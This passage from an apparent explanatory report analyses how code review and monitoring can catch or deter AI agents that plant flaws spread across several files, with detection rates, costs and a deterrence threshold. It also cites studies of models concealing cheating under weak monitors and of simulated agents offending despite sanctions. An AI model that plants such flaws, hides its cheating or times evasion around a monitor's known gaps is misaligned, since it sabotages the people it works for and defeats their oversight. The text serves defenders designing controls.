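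Review can also continue after a change merges. If the defender reads 100 random windows from the whole repository every week, they have an 11.5% chance of detecting a two-part flaw each week, a 50% chance of having detected it by the sixth week and a 77% chance after 12 weeks.

Covering every pair of files is cheap if the defender does it once a week instead of on every change. A list of 505 windows that includes every pair at least once costs about $126 to run with Sonnet 5.5. At a recognition rate of 50%, this weekly check detects at least half of two-part flaws, wherever their parts are. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it produces about five false alarms a week. A company that spends $25 checking each change could add it for about the cost of checking five more changes.

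But the flaw can cause harm in the meantime. If it is as likely to cause harm in any given week as to be found, the harm comes first about half the time. How much this matters depends on whether the company can undo the damage. The shop can correct a negative invoice a month later, but it can't recover customer data that someone has already copied. When the damage can't be undone, detection helps only if it happens before the merge, or at least before the code goes into use.

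### Would the risk of being caught deter an AI agent?

Review may also prevent attempts. Let G be what the author gains if a flaw passes, and L what the author loses if the defender catches it. With detection probability d, the expected payoff of an attempt is

(1 − d) × G − d × L.

Honest work has a payoff of zero on this scale, so an attempt isn't worthwhile once d reaches

G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the defender needs a detection rate of 50% to deter the author. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10% is enough. The 11.5% detection rate from random windows deters an author who would lose at least 7.7 times as much as they could gain. The 2.4% rate from a predictable search with 20 random windows deters an author only if the loss is at least 40 times the gain.

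Yan and colleagues include the cost of making the attempt, K, in their model of the attacker, which lowers the threshold to (G − K)/(G + L). Flaws with more parts are harder to build, which partly makes up for their lower chance of detection. But attackers act on their own estimate of d, so one who underestimates the monitor may not be deterred.

A human employee who plants a flaw could lose a job or go to prison, but it isn't clear what L would be for an AI agent. If the agent doesn't care about being shut down or retrained, L is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. L might be larger for an agent that expects the company to withdraw every copy of the model after a detection than for one that expects other copies to keep running.

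*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a similar threshold for models in training. In its mathematical model, successful cheating earns a reward of 1 and detected cheating earns 0. Cheating reduces the payoff by k in either case, and concealing it reduces the payoff by a further c. On a task that the system can't solve honestly, giving up earns 0, so concealed cheating has a lower expected payoff than giving up only if the monitor detects it with a probability above 1 − c − k. This matches G/(G + L), where the gain G from undetected cheating is 1 − c − k and the loss L from detected cheating is c + k. If c + k = 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 95% of concealed cheating. A weaker monitor may teach the system to conceal its cheating instead of giving it up. A defender who penalizes a model in training for the flaws a monitor finds should therefore also measure the results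 with a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

A larger penalty lowers the threshold, but false alarms limit how far it can fall. If an honest author also suffers the loss L with probability f, the threshold becomes (G + fL)/(G + L), which stays above f however large L is. With 84 windows and a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, f is 57%. People therefore need to review alarms and dismiss the false ones before anyone applies a penalty.

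Experiments give mixed evidence on whether current models respond to such incentives. In Zhang and colleagues' audit experiments, five language models almost always chose the most profitable report when a table showed the payoffs, but did so much less often when they had only a description of the rules. An agent that doesn't work out its chances won't be deterred by them, even if the detection rate is well above the threshold.

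*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town of agents built on xAI's Grok. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. That figure mostly describes a single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime and who kept offending despite receiving 54 of the 57 sanctions. There were fewer crimes when proof of guilt was reliable in four of five matched pairs of runs, so some agents may have responded to the risk of punishment. The results come from one family of models, and the researchers helped design the enforcement system they tested.

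Blocking harmful actions worked much better than punishing them. When the system refused crimes before they took effect, it stopped all 341 attempts in 18 runs. The shop could block its own flaw the same way if its database rejected any quantity below 1, whichever file the order came from. This works for harms the company has thought of, and it doesn't depend on what the author stands to lose.
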